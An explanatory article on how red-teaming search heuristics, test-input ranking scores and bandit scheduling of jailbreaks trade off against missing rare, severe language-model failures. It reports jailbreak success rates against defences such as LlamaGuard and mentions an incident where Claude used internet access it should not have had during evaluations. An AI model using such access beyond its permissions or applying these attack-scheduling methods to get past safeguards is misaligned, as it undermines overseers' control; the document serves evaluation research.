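# How search heuristics miss rare model failures when tests are limited

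## Finding rare failures with a fixed number of tests

Red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately looking for inputs that make it behave badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and who can adapt their tests to the system, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly defines red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Some red teams write prompts by hand, while others use programs, often language models, to write and send thousands of them.

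A model is tested on far fewer queries than it handles in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A harmful output with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear in such an evaluation. At a million queries a day, it would appear about once a day, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out. Testers therefore usually take shortcuts to find failures sooner instead of trying inputs in arbitrary order. These shortcuts also affect which failures they have not found when the tests run out.

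### The parts of a search

The system under test is the *target model*. A *test input* is a prompt, conversation opening or scenario that testers give it. The candidate inputs may form a fixed list, or a generator may write new ones during the search. A *search heuristic* is a rule of thumb for choosing which candidates to run first, which to extend and which to drop. Many heuristics use a *proxy score*, an easily computed estimate of how likely or severe a failure will be. Testers compute it before the full test or instead of it.

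After the target model responds, a *judge* (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether the response is a *failure*, an output or action that meets a stated definition of harm or error. To identify the worst failure, testers also need a *severity*, a number that measures how bad each output is. A stopping rule ends the search no later than when the *test budget* runs out. This budget is a fixed number of target-model calls, tokens or hours.

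*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a heuristic to choose among 30 jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safety restrictions. For each harmful request, the heuristic ranks the jailbreaks, in the simplest version by their past success rates on other requests. The testers then try them in order until one succeeds or they have made five attempts. This stopping rule is suited to finding out whether any jailbreak works but poorly suited to counting how many do, because the testers never try the ones ranked below the first success.

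In that design, the order stays fixed while the testers work on a request. Adaptive searches choose each test based on the results so far. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search as a policy that takes the whole history of inputs and outcomes and returns the next input. One complete run of an adaptive search is a *campaign*. Its tests are not independent, and a lucky early hit can redirect all the later ones.

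### Rare inputs and rare responses

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define an input's *elicitation probability* as the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. A failure can be rare because very few inputs cause it, even if they do so every time, or because the inputs that cause it do so in only a tiny share of their responses.

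Angell and colleagues argue that most safety evaluations focus on varying the input and take only one or a few responses to each. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most probable next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

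Testing each prompt only a few times can give an accurate overall failure rate and still miss many of the prompts that cause failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. A separate run with 150 responses per prompt had almost the same rate, 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the five-response run, 790 produced at least one in the longer run.

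A single failure rate, p, combines both kinds of rarity, and it is defined only relative to a *reference distribution*, a stated distribution of inputs. It is the probability of a failure when a tester draws one input from this distribution and samples one response, which equals the average elicitation probability across the distribution. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one input in 10,000 always fails or that every input fails once in 10,000 responses.

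### What random testing finds

Random testing is the natural baseline for any heuristic. The tester draws n inputs independently from the reference distribution and samples one response to each. One test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 500 tests and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 4.9%. Raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations and is unlikely to appear in a million samples. By the same formula, the chance of seeing it is about 9.5%.

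The formula is the same for both kinds of rarity only if every test uses a fresh input. If a tester instead runs all 500 tests on one randomly chosen input, the chance of finding the failure is still 4.9% when every input fails once in 10,000 responses, but it drops to 0.01% when one input in 10,000 causes all the failures. For finding a first failure with a given number of random tests, fresh inputs are never worse than repeats. Repeating an input is useful when the supply of inputs is limited or when the tester wants to know how dangerous a particular input is.

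The same arithmetic complicates the *attack success rate*, the most common statistic in the field. It is the share of attempted harmful goals for which testers recorded a failure, under stated rules for counting attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress that the rate counts goals, not attacks, despite its name, so more attempts per goal can raise it without any change in the target model. They re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher-scoring method had 392 sampled responses per goal in which to succeed, while the other had one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%.

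*Success@K* is the share of goals for which at least one of the first K attempts produces a failure. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, ordering the jailbreaks by past success against GPT-5.2 gave a Success@K of 36% at K = 1 and 77% at K = 5.

### How a better search can hide a failure

Suppose a model sometimes leaks private data and sometimes deletes a user's files without asking. Each failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 random tests, never both in the same test, and a team can run only 500 tests. The team uses a heuristic that favours inputs similar to those that caused earlier leaks. Among the inputs it selects, leaks are ten times as common as in random tests, and file deletions are a tenth as common.

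| | Random testing | With the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks per test | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| File deletions per test | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of finding a data leak | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Chance of finding a file deletion | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 9.5% | 39.7% |
| Expected number of failing tests | 0.10 | 0.51 |

If file deletion is the more severe of the two failures, the search is now about a tenth as likely to find the worst failure as it was before, even though it has improved by most of the usual measures. Those measures include *recall at budget*, the share of existing failures that a search finds within its budget, which rises on average from 4.9% to 19.9% over the two failures. A 95% chance of seeing a deletion would now take about 300,000 tests. If the heuristic had excluded the relevant inputs altogether, no budget would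 be enough.

The team would probably not notice the difference, because both methods usually find no file deletions. Random testing finds none in 95.1% of runs, and the heuristic search finds none in 99.5%.

The tenfold factors are invented, but searches do narrow as they improve. Tava (2026, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*) trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it only for success. In three training runs, its first-attempt success rate against a fixed target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The average difference in meaning between its attacks on the same goal, calculated from numerical representations of the texts, fell to about 62% of its original value. The final comparison covered only 26 goals, and Tava chose when to stop after seeing interim results. The study measured the variety of attacks, not the number of failures missed, so it is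 evidence that the search narrowed but only indirect evidence that narrowing makes a search miss failures.

### Three goals that need different searches

How much the lost file deletion matters depends on what the team set out to learn. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluations before release generally serve two intertwined goals: stress-testing a model in situations that are very unlikely in ordinary use, and characterising its misbehaviours, including new ones, and how often they will occur. When designing a search, it helps to divide these goals further into finding the single worst failure, finding many kinds of failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

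A search for the worst failure can reasonably concentrate its tests on the inputs that look most dangerous, but it needs a way to measure severity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score each response with a number, such as its length in tokens when the concern is runaway computation, and count it as a severe event if the number reaches a threshold. Jones and colleagues use "worst" differently, defining worst-query risk as the highest elicitation probability among a set of queries. This identifies the query most likely to cause a failure, though that failure need not be the most harmful one. In either case, the search may settle on a bad failure and miss a worse one among the inputs it has stopped trying.

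Testers who want to find many kinds of failure have to spread out their tests. Huang and colleagues separate a failure case, one input on which the model fails, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. One objective they propose counts the cases found in each mode up to a cap, then adds the counts together. With a cap of three, a hundred variants of one failure score 3, while three cases from each of five modes score 15. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also note that many variants of a single jailbreak can inflate raw counts, and they add explicit requirements for diversity and coverage.

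To estimate how often a failure occurs, testers need inputs drawn from the reference distribution, or at least need to know how far the search departed from it. Williams and colleagues uniformly sampled real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Coverage then depends largely on simulating enough conversations and on having an auditing method sensitive enough to spot misbehaviour in them. However, OpenAI does not expect the approach to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

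Red teaming can reach rarer failures because it does not sample from that distribution. Eshra and colleagues note that it therefore shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns against treating the discovery of one failure as an estimate of its probability. In the worked example, a team that read its test results as rates in ordinary use would, on average, overstate the rate of data leaks tenfold and understate the rate of file deletions tenfold.

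How often a model fails can be measured in more than one way. Jones and colleagues define behaviour frequency as the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model responds once to each. With a threshold of one half, a model that always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest has a behaviour frequency of 1 in 10,000, whereas a model that fails on every input once in 10,000 responses has a behaviour frequency of zero. Over many random queries, the aggregate risk is the same for both models.

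### Missed failures, absent failures and false findings

A *null result* is a test or search that recorded no failure. The model may have no such failure among the possible inputs, or the search may have missed an existing failure within its budget, which is a *search error*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities but acknowledges that red teams sometimes fail to find them. The reassurance a null result offers depends on how many tests the testers ran and how they chose them.

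In 2026, Anthropic searched records of cybersecurity evaluations for incidents in which its model Claude had used an internet connection that it should not have had. According to SecurityWeek, a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in that set in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic was searching stored records rather than running new tests, but the error is of the same kind, because reading the selected transcripts more carefully could not have revealed an incident in a set the search had missed.

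The judge can also make the opposite mistake and report a false finding by labelling an acceptable response as a failure. Faulty tests can cause false findings too. Huang and colleagues mention ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers, which make a sound response look like an error. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a human reviewer on 200 responses. The reviewer agreed with 81.1% of the failures the judge flagged, and the judge caught 76.0% of the failures the reviewer identified. The failures the judge missed would count as search errors even though the search had run the right tests.

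False findings matter more as true failures become rarer. Over 10,000 responses to one request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of reporting at least one failure when there are none. Judge error could therefore explain part of the rise to 74.0% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B, but their figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that it does not explain most of it. If the judge's errors were spread evenly over the requests, an error rate above about 1 in 50,000 would by itself have produced more than the 17.9% they observed for Olmo-3-7B. However, the judge may have erred more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

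Outside a constructed example, nobody has a complete list of a model's failures, so recall at budget can't be calculated exactly. Researchers can instead deliberately train failures into a model, called *planted failures*, and count how many of these a search misses.

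## Ranking test inputs by a cheap score before running them

The simplest search heuristic ranks the test inputs once and does not reorder them as results come in. The tester computes a proxy score for each input in a fixed pool and runs the K inputs with the highest scores, where K is the number of tests in the budget. The score might be a small model's estimate of how harmful the response will be, the past success rate of similar inputs, or a measure of the target model's uncertainty.

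Researchers have studied this heuristic most thoroughly on classifiers, which are models that sort images or texts into fixed categories. A labelled test set gives the correct category for every input, so researchers can get a complete list of the failures in the pool, which testers of a language model lack. With that list, they can count how many failures a ranking places within the budget.

### Measuring what a ranking finds

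If the pool contains M failures and F of them are among the top K inputs, recall at budget is F/M. The hit rate, F/K, is the share of tests that reveal a failure. A ranking can have a high hit rate and low recall. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 inputs cause failures, and the top 500 include 400 of them. The hit rate is 80%, but recall is 20%. Even a perfect ranking would reach only 25% recall, because 500 tests can reveal at most 500 of the 2,000 failures.

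Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, correct for this limit with test-relative coverage, which divides F by the smaller of K and M. In the example, it equals 80%. That is a fair score for the ranking, but anyone who mistook it for the share of failures found would overestimate that share fourfold.

The most common measure in this literature is the average percentage of fault detection, or APFD. It covers the whole ranking, so it does not depend on a budget. For a pool of N inputs,

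APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (N × M) + 1/(2N).

A random order has an average percentage of faults detected (APFD) of about 50%. A perfect order, which puts all M failures at the front of a pool of N inputs, scores 1 − M/(2N). That is 99.5% if one input in a hundred fails but only 75% if half of them do, so APFD figures from pools with very different failure rates are hard to compare.

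All these measures count every failure equally. If a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 100 failures, and a ranking puts the worst failure last and the other 99 in the first 99 places, its APFD is 98.5% and its recall is 99% at any budget from 99 to 9,999 tests. A tester looking for the worst failure instead needs to know the chance that the most severe input is among the top K.

### The chance of testing the worst input

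That chance depends on how closely the score follows severity. Suppose a pool has 10,000 inputs, the budget allows 500 tests, and score and severity are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst input has a severity of roughly 3.85. Given that severity, its score is normally distributed with mean 3.85ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To be in the top 5% of the pool, it needs a score above 1.645. Therefore

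P(worst input is in the top 500) ≈ Φ((3.85ρ − 1.645) / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At a correlation of 0.5, the worst input has an expected score of 1.925, only slightly above the cutoff. The formula gives Φ(0.32), or 63%.

| Correlation between score and severity | Chance that the top 500 include the worst input | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
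|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99% | about 200 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 3,100 |
| 0.3 | 30% | about 6,600 |
| 0 | 5% | 9,500 |
| −0.3 | 0.2% | about 9,970 |

The calculation treats the worst input's severity and the cutoff as fixed, although both vary a little from pool to pool. Allowing for the variation in severity changes the chances by less than one percentage point.

A score with a correlation of 0.3 is useful because it makes the worst input six times as likely to be tested as random selection does, but it still leaves that input out in seven pools out of ten. With a correlation of −0.3, the tester would be about one-thirtieth as likely to test the worst input as with random selection.

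The figures also assume that running an input reveals how severe its failure is. This may not hold for a language model that responds differently each time. If the worst input produces its failure in one response out of ten and the tester samples one response per input, the 63% chance of selecting that input becomes a 6% chance of seeing the failure.

### A good correlation that reverses among the worst cases

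Under the normal model, the worst input is easier to catch than other severe ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 500 highest-scoring inputs include the worst input 63% of the time, but on average they include only about 36% of the 100 most severe inputs. This is because expected scores in the model keep rising with severity up to the worst input, which may not be true in a real pool.

Suppose instead that the correlation of 0.8 holds for 9,990 of the inputs, while the ten most severe are scored as if the correlation were −0.3, so their scores tend to be below average. The correlation for the whole pool falls only from 0.80 to about 0.79, because ten inputs barely affect a statistic computed over 10,000. But the chance of testing the worst input falls from 99% to 0.2%, and in about 97% of such pools, the 500 highest-scoring inputs would include none of the ten. Recall among the 100 most severe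 inputs would fall only slightly, from 77% to about 68%.

Measuring the correlation in advance would probably not expose the problem. A pilot sample of 200 randomly chosen inputs would contain none of the ten inputs in about 82% of cases, and the tester would then see a strong correlation. Randomly checking the discarded inputs is a safeguard, but a few checks can easily miss ten inputs among 9,500.

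Such reversals are plausible because testers usually build scores from failures they already know. A score based on alarming words in a prompt will rank openly dangerous requests highly and may predict harmful answers well across most of a pool. But it will rank a routine request near the bottom, even if the most severe failure is the assistant deleting a user's files in response to that request.

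### Ranking by a classifier's own uncertainty

Most classifiers output a probability for each category, and these probabilities can serve as a convenient score. If a model gives nearly equal probabilities to several categories, its top choice is more likely to be wrong. In this research, human labelling is usually scarcer than computing time, so researchers run the model on the whole pool, rank the inputs by its outputs, and pay people to label only the top K.

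*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), an early study, ranked test inputs by the network's confidence, by its uncertainty, and by how far its internal activity differed from its activity on the training data. It tested the rankings on a digit recogniser and on a model that uses simulated images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. APFD, which is higher when failures come earlier in the ranking, ranged from 74.9% to 94.8%.

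A year later, Yang Feng and colleagues proposed DeepGini, which became the standard score for comparison. It is

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²),

where p₁ to p_C are the probabilities that the model gives to the C possible categories. The score is zero when the model puts all its probability on one category, and it is highest when all categories are equally likely. Take two inputs and three categories. For the first input, the model outputs probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and DeepGini is 1 − 0.9606, or about 0.04. For the second, it outputs 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and DeepGini is 1 − 0.345, or about 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.67.

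Other common uncertainty scores use the same probabilities and put these two inputs in the same order:

| Score | Definition | Confident prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Unsure prediction (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 1 minus the sum of squared probabilities | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Softmax confidence | 1 minus the highest probability | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Margin | 1 minus the gap between the two highest probabilities | 0.03 | 0.95 |
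| Entropy | Minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm | 0.11 | 1.08 |

All four scores put the confident prediction at the back of the queue and select the unsure one for testing, even if the confident prediction is wrong and the unsure one is right.

DeepGini's advantage over the simplest of these scores disappeared in a replication. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared DeepGini with 38 other ranking methods on three image tasks and one task of classifying film reviews. Each task had an ordinary test set and a harder one that added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or misspelt text. Because training is partly random, they trained 100 models per task.

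DeepGini beat the more elaborate methods that Feng and colleagues had compared it with, but Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference between DeepGini and softmax confidence. On ordinary handwritten digits, both had an APFD of 98.22%, against 92.48% for a method based on distance from the training data. On the ordinary set of a harder image task, DeepGini scored 70.89% and softmax confidence 70.81%.

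All four uncertainty scores had identical results on the film reviews, 73.52% on the ordinary set and 68.93% on the harder one, because they put the reviews in the same order. A review is either positive or negative, and with only two categories, each score depends only on the higher probability and falls as that probability rises.

The study also includes a real case of a score that tended to rank failing inputs late. Neuron coverage counts how many of a network's internal units an input activates strongly, on the theory that unusual activity reveals more faults. On the ordinary film reviews, one version had an APFD of 26.5%, compared with 50% for a random order, so running the inputs in reverse would have found errors much sooner.

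### Errors the model makes with confidence

Uncertainty ranking works overall because most errors occur where the model is unsure, but it fails on confident errors. Byun and colleagues warned of these in 2019, giving the example of an image that still looks like an ostrich to people after small deliberate changes, but that a classifier labels a panda with 99% confidence.

Confident errors can also do the most damage. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *FAST* that they are more troublesome in applications that depend heavily on high-confidence decisions. Suppose a hospital sends every scan its classifier is unsure about to a doctor and acts automatically on the rest. The doctor has a chance to correct the uncertain errors, but the confident ones go straight into treatment. Uncertainty would still predict errors well across the whole pool, but ranking by it would put the errors that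 go straight into treatment below the ones a doctor could correct.

FAST is designed to move such errors earlier in the test order. Chen and colleagues observe that some of a network's internal features contribute almost nothing to correct predictions but can contribute a great deal to confident wrong ones. For each category, they take training examples that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, set one feature at a time to zero, and record how far the model's average confidence drops. They treat the features with the smallest drops as noise.

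When the model classifies a new input, FAST removes the noisy features for the predicted category, typically around 5% of the features in a late layer, and recomputes the probabilities. The tester then calculates DeepGini or another uncertainty score from the new probabilities. If the noisy features were raising the model's confidence in a wrong prediction, that confidence should fall and the input should move up the ranking.

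On eight image classifiers, FAST had an average APFD of 85.43% on clean images, compared with 82.95% for DeepGini. In a ranking of 10,000 inputs, this difference moves the average position of an error from about 1,700 to about 1,460. On corrupted images, the averages were 73.61% for FAST and 71.18% for DeepGini. The gains were larger at small budgets, where FAST exposed about 14% more errors than uncertainty scores did. On text and speech, it improved APFD by less than one percentage point. These figures count all errors, so they are only indirect evidence about the confident errors that FAST was meant to recover.

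FAST also requires access to a network's internal layers, which outside testers of a commercial model usually do not have. Its settings need care because the best share of features to remove differed between models, and removing features from an early layer sometimes made the ranking worse than removing none.

### Newer methods and simple scores compared

The studies up to 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but their central question, whether any elaborate score reliably beats a simple one, is still open. In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison of 23 existing methods with their new method, DuFP. They used four image and two text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions, for 18 settings in total. In the adversarial versions, half the inputs had been altered to fool the model.

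Most of the newer methods did no better than the simple ones. The simple uncertainty scores had average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7 across the settings, where 1 is best. The more recent methods built specifically to find failures had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7, and FAST averaged 8.3. Three of the recent methods each came first in one setting, but none did very well consistently.

FAST scored below DeepGini on all six clean datasets, the reverse of the 2024 result. A likely explanation is that the networks were different and that Li and colleagues used the recommended settings instead of tuning FAST to each network. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the method, because Jialuo Chen, the lead author of *FAST*, is also an author of the new comparison.

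A selection of their APFD results, in per cent, shows how much the best score depends on the failures in the pool:

| Method | Average rank in all settings | Clothing images, clean | Clothing images, adversarial | House numbers, clean | House numbers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuFP | 1.2 | 87.5 | 66.8 | 90.9 | 65.8 |
| Margin | 5.8 | 83.9 | 51.7 | 88.8 | 50.4 |
| DeepGini | 6.3 | 83.7 | 51.6 | 88.7 | 50.3 |
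| FAST | 8.3 | 82.0 | 51.5 | 86.6 | 49.1 |
| Neuron coverage | 13.6 | 31.9 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 69.4 |

On the adversarial images, DeepGini was hardly better than a random order. Neuron coverage did much worse than random on clean clothing images but was the best method on adversarial house numbers. A tester who chose a score by its results on clean data would have rejected neuron coverage.

DeepGini's failure on adversarial images seems to contradict earlier research, but differences between the attacks probably explain much of the conflict. Feng and colleagues reported an APFD above 98% for DeepGini on adversarial digits, and Weiss and Tonella argued that such inputs gave it an unfair advantage. Many attacks change an image only just enough to make the model choose a wrong category, which leaves the probabilities close together and the error easy to spot. When Weiss and Tonella used corrupted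 digits instead, DeepGini's APFD fell to 87.8%. Some of the attacks that Li and colleagues used keep increasing the model's error after the label has changed, within a fixed limit on how far the image may change, and this can produce confident errors. The two conflicting studies also used different models and mixtures of inputs.

DuFP was the best method in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. It combines two scores because each misses some errors. The first measures how strongly the runner-up category competes with the predicted one, which catches errors near the boundary between categories. The second measures how far the input is from training examples of the predicted category, which catches strange inputs that the model classifies with confidence. DuFP's advantage over uncertainty scores was largest on adversarial clothing images and house numbers, which is consistent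 with the second score catching confident errors.

That result calls for the same caution as FAST's, because each method ranked first in the paper that introduced it. Li and colleagues chose DuFP's main setting using data held out from the training sets but ran its competitors with settings recommended in earlier papers. An independent replication could find a smaller advantage.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked the older methods differently. It compared 15 methods in 30 settings, 22 of which involved classifiers, and averaged the results over budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tests. Distance-based surprise did best on classifiers, finding 105 errors on average, compared with 59 for DeepGini and about 16 for random selection. This method compares an input's distance from the nearest training example of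 the predicted category with that example's distance from the nearest training example in another category.

This was the same kind of score that had lost to DeepGini in the study by Weiss and Tonella. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues counted errors in at most the first 200 places, while APFD covers the entire list, so a ranking that is excellent at the top but mediocre further down would look better by their measure. The choice of internal layer may also have mattered. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* that some selection methods can do worse than random selection if they use an unsuitable layer.

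A ranking that selects only errors can still miss most of them when the budget is small. On one pool of 16,000 Android apps, every app that distance-based surprise selected was an error, at all four budgets. But the pool contained about 580 errors, so recall with 200 tests was only about 34%. No ranking could have found more errors with that budget, and whether the 200 included the worst error would have depended on its score.

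A method can also find many errors that come from only a few underlying faults. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters and treated each cluster as a separate fault. They checked this by retraining models on the errors from one cluster, which fixed many more errors in that cluster than in others. Across all the classifier settings, distance-based surprise found the most clusters, about 10 on average. On the four models that classified ordinary film reviews, however, it found about 120 errors but only 2.2 clusters on average, while random selection found about 20 errors and 3.4 clusters. Some of the clusters came from very few errors, so the difference in clusters is uncertain, but distance-based surprise clearly found no more variety than random selection despite finding six times as many errors.

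None of these results measures how well a score would work on a language model that writes free text. Li and colleagues note that their method cannot be applied directly to generative systems, because it defines a failure as a wrong category and computes the score from the predicted category, and generative systems do not predict categories. A language model does assign probabilities to possible next words, but it can assign high probabilities to the words of a harmful answer. Testers therefore have to find another score and measure how well it tracks severity, including among the rare inputs that matter most.

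## Giving more tests to what has failed before

A tester who ranks the inputs once cannot correct a bad ranking during the search. A common alternative is to divide the possible tests into *sources*, such as jailbreaks, topics or styles of prompt, and give more tests to the sources that have produced more failures. This heuristic suits language models that write free text, because it needs only a record of which tests produced failures. Its weakness is that a severe failure has no effect on the record until it has happened.

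The simplest version is a fixed ranking by past success, which takes almost no effort and works as long as what worked best before still does. If the target model or its defences have changed, the tester needs a way to update the ranking.

### Updating the ranking with Thompson sampling

Choosing repeatedly among sources with unknown success rates is called a *bandit problem*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record may never learn that another pays better, but continuing to try them all wastes money on the bad ones. Thompson sampling, a standard compromise, chooses sources partly at random, favoring those that have done well while leaving some chance for those with little evidence against them.

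*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* applies it to 30 jailbreaks and keeps a probability distribution for the success rate of each. If a jailbreak succeeded on a share p of past requests, it starts with a Beta(α, β) distribution, where

α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1.

A Beta distribution covers the values between 0 and 1. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as α and β grow. For each new harmful request, the procedure has four steps:

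1. Draw one random success rate for every jailbreak from its distribution.
2. Sort the jailbreaks by these draws, highest first.
3. Try them in that order until one succeeds or five have failed.
4. For each jailbreak tried, add 1 to α if it succeeded or 1 to β if it failed, and leave the others unchanged.

Suppose one jailbreak succeeded on 60% of past requests and another on 20%. They start at Beta(4, 3) and Beta(2, 5), with means of 57% and 29%. The weaker one gets the higher draw about 12% of the time. If the stronger one then fails on three requests while the weaker one goes untried, the stronger one's distribution becomes Beta(4, 6), with a mean of 40%. The weaker one now gets the higher draw about 29% of the time.

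The 5 in the formula gives a jailbreak's whole history the same weight as five new results, although the historical rates came from 50 requests, so the ranking can change quickly. But a jailbreak near the bottom gets no new results until a high draw moves it up.

### When the historical ranking is out of date

The study compared four ways of ordering the jailbreaks: the fixed historical ranking, Thompson sampling, a ranking by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's ranking adjusted for the successes and failures so far. GPT-4o receives the request, the historical success rates, and descriptions of the jailbreaks and the target model. The adjustment is mild, so a jailbreak with 20 failures and no successes drops only about three places relative to an untried one.

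The researchers tested each method on 100 new harmful requests. The fixed ranking left little room for improvement on two of the three target models, with a Success@5 of 99% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 90% on Gemma-4-26B. Random exploration wastes attempts when the old ranking is still good, so Thompson sampling did worse on Gemma-4-26B. Its Success@5 was slightly lower, at 87%, and its Success@1 was 49.8%, compared with 59% for the fixed ranking.

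GPT-5.2 was harder to break, and the researchers also tested it behind three defences. Backtranslation uses the model's answer to infer what the user was really asking for. SmoothLLM runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a separate classifier that screens inputs and outputs for unsafe content. The table gives Success@5 on GPT-5.2, in per cent:

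| Method | No defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed historical ranking | 77.0 | 62.0 | 51.0 | 19.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Language-model ranker | 79.0 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 28.0 |
| Ranker with feedback | 79.8 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 34.6 |

With LlamaGuard in place, the fixed ranking's Success@5 fell from 77% to 19%. The jailbreak that had historically ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most successful. The fixed ranking's Success@3 was also 19%, so its fourth and fifth attempts added no successes.

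The outdated order explains only part of that fall, because LlamaGuard also blocks attacks that would otherwise have worked. The ranker with feedback reached 34.6%, so a better order could recover at least 15.6 of the 58 lost percentage points. The highest success rate any order could reach is the share of requests on which at least one of the 30 jailbreaks works.

Feedback sometimes reduced the number of attempts needed without finding many more failures. Under Backtranslation, Thompson sampling raised Success@1 from 12% to 25.4% but raised Success@5 by only 0.2 percentage points. The fixed ranking already had useful jailbreaks in its top five, but in the wrong order.

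The researchers then removed the historical data, which reduced the fixed ranking to a random order. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, Success@5 for this method fell from 77% to 19%, coincidentally the same drop as under LlamaGuard. The language-model ranker still reached 55%, the ranker with feedback 61% and Thompson sampling 64%. Thompson sampling started with no information and learned most of what it needed during the 100 requests. On the other two target models, the random order scored 83% and 74%, and the other three methods scored between 80% and 97%. The figures are all whole percentages, which suggests single runs over the 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little.

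The order of the requests also mattered, because early results influence which jailbreaks the testers try later. Across five orders, Success@5 varied by 2 to 8 percentage points for Thompson sampling, depending on the target model and defence, and by at most 2 for the ranker with feedback. Under SmoothLLM, Thompson sampling's range was 8 points, about twice its average advantage of 3.8 points over the fixed ranking, so a team that runs only one campaign could easily mistake a lucky order for a better method.

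### Learning across trillions of combinations

Keeping a separate record for each source works for 30 jailbreaks but not for trillions of possible tests, almost all of which will never run. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines about 50,000 harmful requests with about 13,000 tactics to write instructions for an attacking model. Using two tactics per instruction gives over 8 trillion combinations.

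Zymet and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a combination of texts will succeed. The network takes numerical representations of the texts as input, so each result also changes its predictions for similar combinations. For each test, the system picks 500 combinations at random. It draws a number for each from a normal distribution, with the network's prediction as the mean and a wider spread where there is less evidence. It then runs the combination with the highest number and updates the network. The system was not allowed to reuse successful combinations, so it could not raise its score by repeating them.

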